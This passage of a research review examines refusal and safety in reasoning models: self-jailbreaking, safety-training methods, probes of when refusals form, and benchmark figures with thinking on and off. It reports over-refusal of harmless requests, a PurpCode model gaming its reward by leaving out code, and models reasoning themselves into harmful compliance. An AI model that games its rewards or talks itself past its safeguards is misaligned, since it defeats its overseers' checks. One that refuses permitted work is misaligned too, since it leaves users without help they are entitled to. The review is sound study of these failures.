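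Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in two models that they describe as trained only by reinforcement learning. One of them, Nemotron, is weak evidence against Cho and colleagues, because Nvidia built it on a model already distilled from R1. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is a better counterexample. Its developers trained it on 47,000 mathematics problems, which may be enough to cause changes that lighter training would not.

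Imitation may do more harm because it pushes a model towards text it would not have written. Kini and colleagues measured how far some 1.5-billion-parameter models had diverged from the chat model in behaviour. On harmless moral questions, the divergence was 19 for reinforcement learning, 27 for distillation and 410 for imitation of thinking traces. On prompts that invited offensive text, all three values were between 346 and 474, so reinforcement learning doesn't always keep a model close to its original behaviour.

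### Fifty safety examples

If refusals disappear because nothing in the training data calls for them, adding examples that call for refusal should help. Yong and Bach took the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train s1.1-7B and mixed in examples of a model reasoning about a harmful request under a written safety policy. They then repeated the training from the same starting model.

Adding fifty safety examples, about 5% of the training mixture, reduced compliance on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9% without lowering scores in mathematics and science. The same approach reduced compliance from 81.7% to 8.1% in a model based on Llama. The examples probably restored the link between recognising harm and refusing, as Cao and colleagues' results would lead us to expect, since so few examples could hardly have taught the models what is harmful.

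About 37% of the safe answers still came after a trace that contained self-jailbreaking, but the model had become less compliant overall and refused anyway. Self-jailbreaking in a trace therefore doesn't prove that the answer will be harmful.

The remedy worked less well on prompts written to get around refusals. On WildJailbreak, the Llama-based model complied with 24.6% of the prompts. A version trained on all 1,000 safety examples did only slightly better, at 21.4%, which suggests more examples of the same plain kind add little. RECAP, a method that trains models on flawed reasoning so they learn to correct it, reduced compliance to 11.3%. Yong and Bach did not measure over-refusal in their main evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the fifty examples made the model decline more harmless requests.

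### Teaching a model its safety rules

Safety training can also give a model explicit rules to reason about. Older safety training left models to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers. Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches models the text of the rules in two stages.

In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety rules and writes a trace that applies them before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers. The model has to reproduce reasoning that cites rules that are no longer in the prompt, so it learns to recall them.

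In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and a grader with access to the rules rewards answers that follow them. The grader is not shown the trace, because rewarding it could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good while doing something else.

This training is the most likely reason that o1-preview did better than GPT-4o on both harmful requests and harmless borderline ones, although the models also differed in other ways. Written rules can help with both because they cover what a model should allow as well as what it should decline.

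Rules about which requests to refuse work poorly for dual-use requests. A network administrator and an attacker may use the same words to ask how a type of malware spreads between computers. A model that has to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable will either refuse the administrator or answer the attacker in full.

OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method based on assessing the model's answer instead of the user's request, with GPT-5 in August 2025. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's safety, another scores its helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. In an invented example, full working instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation with advice on defence might score 0.7 for helpfulness and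 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. The model learns to give the most helpful answer within the safety limits, without having to guess the user's motives.

OpenAI reported that this approach improved safety, especially on dual-use requests, and made models more helpful. The models' unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful, an improvement that a harmful compliance rate wouldn't show.

### PurpCode: rules for code

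In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) adapted deliberative alignment to programming. A coding model can do harm by helping an attacker or by writing insecure code for an honest user, and PurpCode trains it to avoid both. The first stage teaches it rules. A model writes candidate training examples using general safety guidelines and advice about the security flaws that each request might cause. It considers what the user wants, works through a checklist, and either refuses or helps with the safe part of the request. Only answers that pass automatic checks become training examples.

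The second stage uses reinforcement learning with the same group comparison as R1-Zero, but the rewards cover several goals. A scanner checks the code for security flaws, and tests check that it works. One language model checks whether the output helps with attacks, and another checks for over-refusal by confirming that the model being trained properly answers basic security questions.

At first, an answer earned 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. The model then learned to leave out code, because an answer without code can't contain insecure code. Dai and colleagues found the same loophole in other techniques for secure coding. Liu and colleagues closed most of it by changing the rewards for secure-coding tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code.

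With these numbers, the model can still earn more by refusing a difficult task than by attempting it. If it has a 70% chance of writing secure code, an attempt earns 0.7 on average and a refusal earns 0.8, so attempting the task is better only when the chance of success is above 80%. Refusing ordinary programming problems or basic security questions earns nothing, so training on those discourages refusals. How often the finished model refuses will depend on the balance between these rewards.

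One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to get this balance right. A user asks the model to write a program that sends an email and to leave out security measures, and the model declines. But an email program is harmless in itself, and the model could have written a secure one and explained the change.

The training used about 93,000 basic safety prompts, 69,000 about insecure code and 24,000 about help with attacks. The insecure code behind the first group covered 90 recognised types of flaw. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting model, PurpCode-32B, was safer on cybersecurity tests than o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They also report that the training reduced over-refusal and preserved the model's ability to write working code. The team won the defenders' side of Amazon's Nova AI Challenge in 2025.

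PurpCode covers only Python and relies on a scanner. Yu and colleagues found that scanners miss many exploitable flaws, so a model trained to pass a scanner's checks may still write vulnerable code.

### What safety training costs

Safety training can in turn weaken a model's reasoning, a loss researchers call the "safety tax". If the tax were large and unavoidable, developers would have to choose between a model that reasons well and one that refuses reliably.

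Mao and colleagues designed Chain-of-Guardrail to reduce this drawback by changing only the part of the trace that goes wrong. The model first writes a trace for a harmful request, and a classifier identifies any self-jailbreaking. In one version, the model keeps its original recognition of the risk and rewrites the later steps. In the other, it keeps the whole trace and adds a self-check at the end that corrects the mistake. This second version trains the model only on the self-check and the final answer, so it doesn't learn to imitate the faulty reasoning.

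They compared this with four earlier methods on Qwen3-32B. The safety figures are averages over five tests and the reasoning figures over four tests of science, mathematics and code:

| Added safety training | Harmful compliance | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8% |
| SafeChain | 38.8% | 77.2% |
| SafePath | 28.2% | 72.7% |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0% |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0% |
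| Chain-of-Guardrail, self-check | 9.9% | 83.6% |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, rewriting | 6.1% | 84.9% |

The loss in reasoning ranged from less than one point to 13 points and bore little relation to the gain in safety. SafeChain lowered reasoning by more than 8 points and made the model hardly any safer, while the rewriting method produced the safest model and the smallest loss. Mao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, which may favour their own method, and these tests don't measure over-refusal. But even among the four older methods, larger losses in reasoning didn't consistently come with larger gains in safety.

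Safety training probably weakens reasoning partly because the model is trained on text that another model wrote, which may also be why learning to reason by imitation weakens refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) avoids this by having the model generate its own safety examples. A model that has stopped refusing can often still reason correctly about harm when steered towards a refusal, and *ThinkSafe* trains the model on the reasoning it produces this way. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, this produced better safety than reinforcement learning, with similar reasoning scores and much less computing time.

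*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this idea with OPSA, a method that corrects the model token by token as it writes, whereas ThinkSafe trains the model to imitate whole answers collected in advance. OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe on safety in all five model configurations tested, by an average of 4 points, and preserved reasoning better. A general increase in refusals didn't explain the gain. The result suggests that safety training works best when it concentrates on the few points in an answer that determine whether the model helps or refuses.

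Reinforcement learning can also restore refusals. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), rewarding safe answers raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rates across nearly all types of harmful request, while training the model to imitate safety examples produced smaller and less consistent gains. For some types, such as defamation, imitation left the model worse than before. The models trained by reinforcement learning also reasoned better than those trained by imitation.

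Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the exact losses may differ in the largest models. Still, the results suggest that learning to reason does not reduce safety by a fixed amount. The same starting model lost about 6 points of safety or about 40 depending on its reasoning training, and fifty examples reversed most of the loss in a similar model. The losses come mainly from training a model to solve problems without including any reason to refuse, and developers can change both the problem-solving training and that omission.

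## When in the thinking a model decides to refuse

Yong and Bach's model sometimes argued in its reasoning trace for helping and then refused anyway, so a trace can look like deliberation without determining the answer. Deliberative alignment is based on the assumption that teaching a model to reason better about safety improves its refusals. That should hold if the trace produces the decision, but if the decision forms earlier and the trace only follows it, more careful-looking reasoning may change very little.

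### Predicting a refusal before the thinking

Probes like those of Cao and colleagues read a model's internal state, which consists of thousands of numbers, called activations, that the model computes at each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on requests where they know whether the model refused, then test the probe on new ones.

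A common measure of a probe's success is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability of refusal to a randomly chosen request that the model refused than to a randomly chosen request that it answered. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Ri and colleagues, at Princeton University, applied a probe to the first token of the thinking trace in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, made up of 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts from FORTRESS about threats to national security and public safety. Their main harmless set had 2,885 prompts, most of which look dangerous but aren't, and they expanded it to 6,750 for the probe.

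Qwen3-8B complied with 91.2% of the difficult FORTRESS prompts but only 11.9% of those in AdvBench, a standard set of plainly harmful requests. The harmful compliance rates in this study are therefore much higher than an ordinary user would see.

The probe predicted the final outcome with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the set of prompts. These results held for harmful and harmless prompts separately, so the probe wasn't just distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was 76–88%. A second classifier, given only the first word of the trace, did little better than chance, so the activations contained information that the word didn't. This information was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt, just before the thinking began.

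### Why a prediction isn't yet a decision

The probe may have detected something about the request that makes refusal likely, such as how dangerous it looks. A person who read only the requests could probably guess many of the outcomes. Ri and colleagues' control used the first word of the trace, not the text of the request, so it can't rule out this explanation. Cao and colleagues found a strong signal of harm at the end of the request even in models that went on to comply.

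A small medical experiment, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), separates recognising harm from refusing. The researchers gave a model 20 unsafe clinical requests, and it refused 14. In 11 of those 14 cases, signs of concern appeared while the model was still reading the request. Refusal language appeared at that stage in only five, but in all 14 once the model began to answer. The model showed the same concerns about the six requests it answered, but did not form a refusal.

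A probe can also detect what a model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and tested probes just before the model named a wrong answer. A probe trained to predict the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, when chance was about 18.6%. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on exam questions with thinking on, so this problem doesn't affect every probe. But the refusal probe could be detecting the rest of the opening sentence, which the one-word control wouldn't reveal.

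To find out whether an early signal causes a decision, researchers have to change the signal. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for the decision to use a software tool. Before two small reasoning models began thinking, probes predicted their decisions with an AUROC above 0.90. The researchers then pushed the models' activations towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none.

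In one example, a user asked for a song, but the model's only tool set the volume. The model originally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it set the volume to 100 and used its trace to defend this as the correct response instead of correcting it. However, the researchers kept pushing while the model was thinking, so the experiment doesn't show that the decision was complete before the thinking began. Nobody has shown this for the refusal signal that Ri and colleagues found either.

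### How soon the outcome settles

Ri and colleagues also tested how much of the trace a model needs before its outcome is settled. They generated eight traces for each prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each of these openings they drew eight final answers and recorded the share that were refusals, $q$. They then calculated

$$\text{continuation variance} = \text{average of } 4q(1-q)$$

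If half the answers are refusals, $q$ is 0.5 and the value is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. If 95% are refusals, the value is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, and if all of them are, it is 0. Eight flips of a fair coin often don't split evenly, so for them the value averages 0.875, not 1.

All four models scored below 0.2 after only 20% of the trace, and their scores fell further as the opening grew longer. A model therefore nearly always made the same decision about whether to refuse when its answers shared an opening.

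Some prompts could still be undecided when the average is below 0.2. If one opening in five led to a 50% chance of refusal and the other four each always led to the same outcome, the average would be 0.175. The measure can also miss a change that happens between two cuts. If the model answers directly from a shortened trace, a refusal rate of 5% at the first cut and 95% at the last would give 0.19 at both cuts.

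Ri and colleagues therefore also looked for switches between refusal and compliance within the traces. Three language models labelled each sentence in the traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Depending on the model studied, 15–34% of traces switched at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from the trace up to the switch and 100 from the trace just after it.

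Depending on the model, 71–92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three-quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.20 switches per trace, of which 0.10 had a significant effect, and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.32, of which 0.09 did. Back-and-forth in a trace is therefore a poor sign that the model is weighing its decision.

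These figures probably understate the text's influence somewhat. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% wouldn't be statistically significant. A model that already refuses 98% of the time also can't refuse much more often.

When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction of the text 87–98% of the time. This fits Yong and Bach's finding that an excuse in the trace strengthened the internal signal for compliance. Yong and Bach studied traces in which the model had made an excuse, while Ri and colleagues sampled traces of every kind, so the effect can be real in traces with excuses and rare overall.

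### Fixing the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues instead held the whole trace fixed. They gave four models up to 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five traces for each prompt and drew five answers from every trace. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT and compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation among answers from the same trace. If half the traces always lead to a score of 0 and the other half to a score of 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers and 0 within each trace.

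| Model | Average spread across all answers | With the trace fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of this reduction would occur even if the traces had no influence. Suppose one of a prompt's 25 answers complies fully and the others refuse. The spread across all 25 is about 0.20. Within the trace that has the compliant answer, the spread is 0.4, and within each of the other four it is 0, so the average is 0.08. The spread has fallen by more than half, even though the compliant answer may have been due to chance.

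Prompts for which different traces led to opposite outcomes are much stronger evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 of them in each of the two models they examined more closely. For each of these prompts, the answers from any one trace nearly all agreed. If every answer were an independent coin flip, all five answers would agree within each of five traces for only about one prompt in a million. The request alone can't have settled the outcome for these prompts.

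A complete trace often ends by stating whether the model will help, so holding the whole trace fixed doesn't show where the decision formed. The researchers therefore cut the traces for 32 of these prompts after each sentence and let the model finish ten times from every cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome usually settled within the first few sentences, and often after the first. Of two opening sentences with almost the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models had learned from DeepSeek's R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually over the whole trace.

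The two teams' results are largely compatible. Ri and colleagues studied all kinds of prompts and found that the outcome was usually predictable at the start. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked prompts that a model might either answer or refuse. In the distilled Llama model, a chance difference in the opening sentence often decided even these cases, and the rest of the trace then had little effect.

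Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's outcome was almost fixed after 20% of the trace. This seems to conflict with the finding that some prompts settled gradually, but those prompts were unusual. The model's spread across all answers was only 0.045, so it gave nearly the same result every time on most prompts, and a few exceptions would hardly affect an average. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without learning its function, while GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment. The models also differ in size, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

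*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) provides some evidence that later thinking matters. In two versions of s1-7B, a probe's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose steadily from 50 before the trace to 75–80 at its end. However, the researchers trained the probe only on complete traces, so it may have missed information that was present earlier in a different form.

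### Failures at the start and end of the trace

Two teams have tried to find the point at which DeepSeek's distilled models lose their refusals, and they disagree. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, measured an internal signal associated with refusal in ordinary chat models and in distilled models from the same families. The signal was similar in both groups while the models read a harmful request, but at the first generated token it dropped sharply in the distilled models while staying strong in the chat models.

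Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that the refusal signal stayed high during the thinking and dropped sharply only in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Both teams studied the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B models, so differences between models can't explain their disagreement.

The probes' training data may explain this. Yin and colleagues trained them on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting a harmful subject rather than a refusal. The high signal during the trace might then mean only that the model still recognised the harm, as Cao and colleagues' results would also suggest.

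Yang and colleagues also inserted a single safety-related word at the start of the trace, which cut harmful compliance on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen model. They then trained an artificial token for the same purpose. The Llama model's rate was 2.2% with the token at the start of the trace, but 41.9% with it before the user's request. This is good evidence that the start of the trace can cause a refusal.

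Yin and colleagues switched off about 3% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They chose heads that weakened the refusal signal at the end of the trace, and harmful compliance fell below 10%. The end of the trace can therefore matter too. Both accounts could be partly right, because a trace that starts differently may never reach the state in which those heads suppress a refusal.

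### Decisions that form later

Reasoning models don't always settle early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B. On a broad test of mostly recall questions, probes could often identify the final answer near the start of the trace, well before the text revealed it. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed, so the models seem to have used the reasoning to reach their answers.

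Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning often reaches a point after which further steps no longer affect the answer. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) put this point at a median of 49% of the way through the trace for agents choosing their next action. The preferred action changed six times on average before settling.

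*Why2Speak* (2026) studies models deciding whether to intervene in a situation. Probes could partly identify the type of situation before the reasoning began, but the signal for the decision appeared only late in the trace. Refusals might look more like this pattern if models deliberated about them.

Refusing may usually be more like answering a recall question than working through a scientific problem. Ri and colleagues' prompts were hard in that models often responded wrongly, but responding correctly may not take many steps. A model that has learned to associate certain kinds of request with refusal can respond at once, and longer thinking won't help if that association is wrong.

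### What defences cost

Safety reminders can also make a model more cautious about harmless requests, possibly because the model settles early on whether to refuse and tends to continue in the direction of its opening. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a short safety phrase at the start of the trace raised the distilled Llama model's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4%.

Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on their four models. Three insert safety text or checks while the model is thinking, and six retrain the model. No defence lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal on any of the models. The table shows three of them. The reminder is a sentence about safety at the start of the trace, STAR-1 trains the model on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, and RAPO rewards it for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk. Each pair gives the harmful compliance rate and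 then the over-refusal rate:

| Model | No defence | Reminder | STAR-1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 41.0% / 45.5% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 39.2% / 49.8% | 17.7% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 71.7% / 14.8% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

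With the reminder, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 68.1% of harmful prompts and 71.9% of harmless ones. It refused much more often than it had without the reminder, but it no longer usefully distinguished between the two sets.

ThinkSafe, which trains a model on safety reasoning the model wrote itself, had a more favourable effect on Qwen3-8B. Harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, and over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. The sum of the two rates fell from 92.9% to 75.5%, so the model's refusals distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better. The model may not have become better at recognising harm, because a model that refuses almost nothing has a sum near 100% however well it recognises harm, and a stricter threshold for refusal can lower the sum by itself. Developers would still have to decide whether a 56-point fall in harmful compliance justifies a rise of nearly 39 points in refusals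 of harmless prompts.

STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, raising harmful compliance by 45 points. The model had already received deliberative alignment, and training it to imitate another model's text may have disrupted what it had learned, as reasoning training by imitation can. ThinkSafe lowered GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance to 18.8% but raised its over-refusal to 52.3%.

Mao and colleagues found that STAR-1 made a model much safer, but their comparison left out over-refusal. Yang and colleagues found that STAR-1 raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal on XSTest from 1.6% to 44.8%. On the same model, a short safety phrase raised over-refusal only to 6.0% and cut harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 39.8% to 18.4%. The 6.0% figure may be low partly because XSTest is easier than the harmless sets that Ri and colleagues chose.

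The defences also rarely made models deliberate more. Inserting safety text usually reduced the number of switches in the trace, including those that affected the answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly describes much of current models' safety reasoning as a "rubber-stamp".

### Running the same model without its trace

If thinking helped a model make better safety decisions, turning it on should reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Ri and colleagues compared each prompt's majority outcome with thinking on and off, and found that no model improved on both measures. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70–97% of prompts kept the same outcome. Thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

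If the decision changes on 30% of the 2,500 harmful prompts, that is 750 prompts, so thinking can alter many decisions. But in these models it mostly altered how cautious they were. Much of this effect may come from the opening of the trace, which would explain how thinking can change the outcome but rarely does so after the first 20%.

A majority vote misses shifts that leave the majority unchanged, such as a rise in refusals from 55% to 95%. When the researchers counted any movement in the right direction, their overall conclusion held, with Phi-4-Reasoning a mild exception. They also cut traces short and forced models to keep thinking past their natural stopping point. More thinking generally made the models more compliant, except for GPT-OSS-20B, but thinking past that point changed little.

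A model trained to think before every answer may behave unusually when it has to reply without a reasoning trace, which could distort the comparison in either direction. The four models have between 7 and about 20 billion parameters, and much larger models may make better use of their thinking. Ri and colleagues found a similar early signal in Qwen3-32B, but they did not run the on-and-off comparison on it.

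## Refusal rates with thinking switched on and off

Ri and colleagues found that thinking made small open-weight models either more or less cautious, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Other teams have run the same comparison on larger and commercial models, with conflicting results. In the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, thinking often increases the number of harmful answers. In Anthropic's Claude models, it usually reduces that number, and often reduces refusals of harmless requests as well.

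### Tests by outside researchers

As a first step in their work on self-jailbreaking, Mao and colleagues checked whether thinking affected safety at all. They gave three Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak with thinking off and again with thinking on. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, judged which answers were harmful:

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Additional harmful answers |
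|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | 120 |
| 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | 66 |
| 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | 212 |

The increases at 8B and 32B are too large to be due to chance. The increase at 14B is only about twice its standard error, so it is less certain. The larger models were somewhat safer with thinking off, but with thinking on, the 32B model gave as many harmful answers as the 8B model.

The size of the 32B model's increase is also less certain than its direction. In the paper's main experiments, the same model gave harmful answers to 35.2% of a smaller sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts, not 41.5%. Mao and colleagues didn't include harmless prompts when they compared thinking on and off, so the comparison can't show whether thinking impaired the models' judgement or made them more willing to answer everything.

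*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model family and reached a different conclusion. It used 1,128 harmful requests, spread evenly over six subjects and three levels of severity. A language model rated each answer on two scales from 0 to 3, one for risk and one for how easily someone could put the answer into practice. Thinking increased the risk in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and in the largest, with 235 billion. In the mid-sized models, it made answers less risky and harder to put into practice, and refusals more common.

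Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model treats a malicious goal as a reasonable premise and works towards it. That may be right, but only one model in the comparison is that large, so the cause could be something else about its training. The cause is probably not that the model activates only some of its parameters for each token, because a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model does the same and had the best overall safety score of the 19 reasoning models in the study.

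The *FlagEval Findings Report* covers four models from different developers. The FlagEval team wrote 120 direct harmful prompts, 20 in each of six categories, and 96 jailbreak prompts. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT's grader. The table converts their percentages into numbers of prompts on which a model gave harmful help, with thinking off and then on. The last column counts only the 40 direct prompts about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons or drugs:

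| Model | Direct prompts (of 120) | Jailbreak prompts (of 96) | Cybercrime, weapons and drugs (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34 → 32 | 33 → 24 | 19 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 → 39 | 72 → 32 | 10 → 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 → 36 | 54 → 61 | 8 → 20 |

The FlagEval team describes the effect of thinking as mixed for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, for which they say thinking "apparently reduces harmful output" in most categories. The counts don't support this exception. Sonnet 4 improved by one prompt in each of two categories and stayed the same in the other four, three of which were already at zero. A difference of two prompts out of 120 could easily be chance.

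The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B are much clearer. Turning thinking on more than doubled Qwen3-235B's harmful answers to direct prompts, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for the same model. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash helped with 17 more of the direct prompts but 40 fewer of the jailbreak prompts. Thinking may have helped it recognize disguised requests but also given it more opportunity to find an innocent reading of plain ones.

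Switching thinking on increased harmful answers most on technical subjects. Across the four models, harmful answers to the 40 prompts in the last column rose from 43 to 71. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B account for nearly all of the increase, and the other two models hardly changed. Gao and colleagues also found that answers about cybersecurity and privacy were the most practicable of any subject, even when the model had recognised that the user was planning an attack. However, 40 prompts per model is a small sample.

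Reasoning effort made no visible difference to GPT-5, which gave harmful help on 4 of the 120 direct prompts at minimal effort, 6 at low, 7 at medium and 5 at high. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B helped with 3 at low effort and 2 each at medium and high. Both models refused nearly all the prompts at every setting, so the test had little room to detect a change.

Reasoning effort may matter more when the harm is less obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that models refuse less often when they have to infer a harmful aim than when the user states it. When the aim had to be inferred, more reasoning effort increased refusals but did not close the gap.

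### Anthropic's figures for its own models

The largest published comparison is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It covers four models, each with thinking off and on. The standard test uses about 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 sensitive topics, in seven languages. Some prompts are harmful, and the others are harmless but touch on the same topics.

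Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.53% of the harmful requests with thinking off and 99.74% with thinking on. That is 47 failures per 10,000 requests without thinking and 26 with it, a reduction of 0.21 percentage points, or 45% in relative terms. The error margins don't overlap, so the difference is probably real.

Anthropic also built an experimental test because recent models had come close to perfect scores on the standard one. It has 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts, all in English and all written by a model. The harmful ones state their purpose less openly, and the harmless ones come with elaborate justifications or an academic setting. The table gives failures per 10,000 prompts, with thinking off and then on:

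| Model | Test | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 47 → 26 | 80 → 56 |
| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 43 → 18 | 74 → 93 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 263 → 147 | 10 → 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Standard | 155 → 105 | 33 → 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | Harder | 89 → 75 | 6 → 2 |
| Opus 4.5 | Harder | 87 → 58 | 95 → 71 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Harder | 156 → 165 | 1,169 → 532 |
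| Haiku 4.5 | Harder | 95 → 181 | 715 → 487 |

Thinking reduced both kinds of failure in five of the eight rows, although a few of the changes are so small that they may be due to chance. The sum of the two rates fell in all eight. Thinking therefore seems to have made these models better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, unlike those that Ri and colleagues tested.

Sonnet 4.5's result on the harder test is the best evidence that thinking can improve a model's judgement. With thinking on, its over-refusal rate fell from 11.69% to 5.32%, while its rate of unsafe answers barely changed. Anthropic explains that Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat a detailed backstory as an attempt to fake legitimacy. In one example, a medical student described a hospital placement at length and asked which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, partly because the details seemed designed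 to win its trust. Thinking may let the model set the backstory aside and consider the request itself.

Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the four, moved in the other direction on harmful requests. With thinking on, its harmless response rate on the harder test fell from 99.05% to 98.19%. Its unsafe answers therefore nearly doubled, an increase of roughly 600 over the full 70,000 prompts, which is far too many to be chance. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so thinking made it more compliant with both kinds. For every additional unsafe answer, it answered two to three more harmless requests. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how dangerous the unsafe answers are.

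On the standard test, the language of a harmful request affected how often Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly more than thinking did. Combined results with thinking on and off show harmless responses to 99.11% of harmful requests in English and 99.87% in Arabic, or 89 failures per 10,000 in English and 13 in Arabic. The model was also more cautious with harmless requests in Arabic, wrongly refusing 1.09% of them, compared with 0.37% in English.

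Anthropic's figures also don't measure how much harm each unsafe answer could do. The fall from 47 to 26 would leave the total harm unchanged if thinking made the remaining unsafe answers 81% more useful for causing harm. That seems unlikely for simple requests but more plausible for a long technical task.

Anthropic chose these prompts itself and uses the standard test to find problems to correct during training. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, for example, it found that the model refused too many harmless requests that included images, and later training reduced the problem. The scores may therefore be somewhat better than they would be on prompts Anthropic had never seen. This affects the scores themselves more than the comparison between thinking on and off, since both settings benefit.

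### Why the studies disagree

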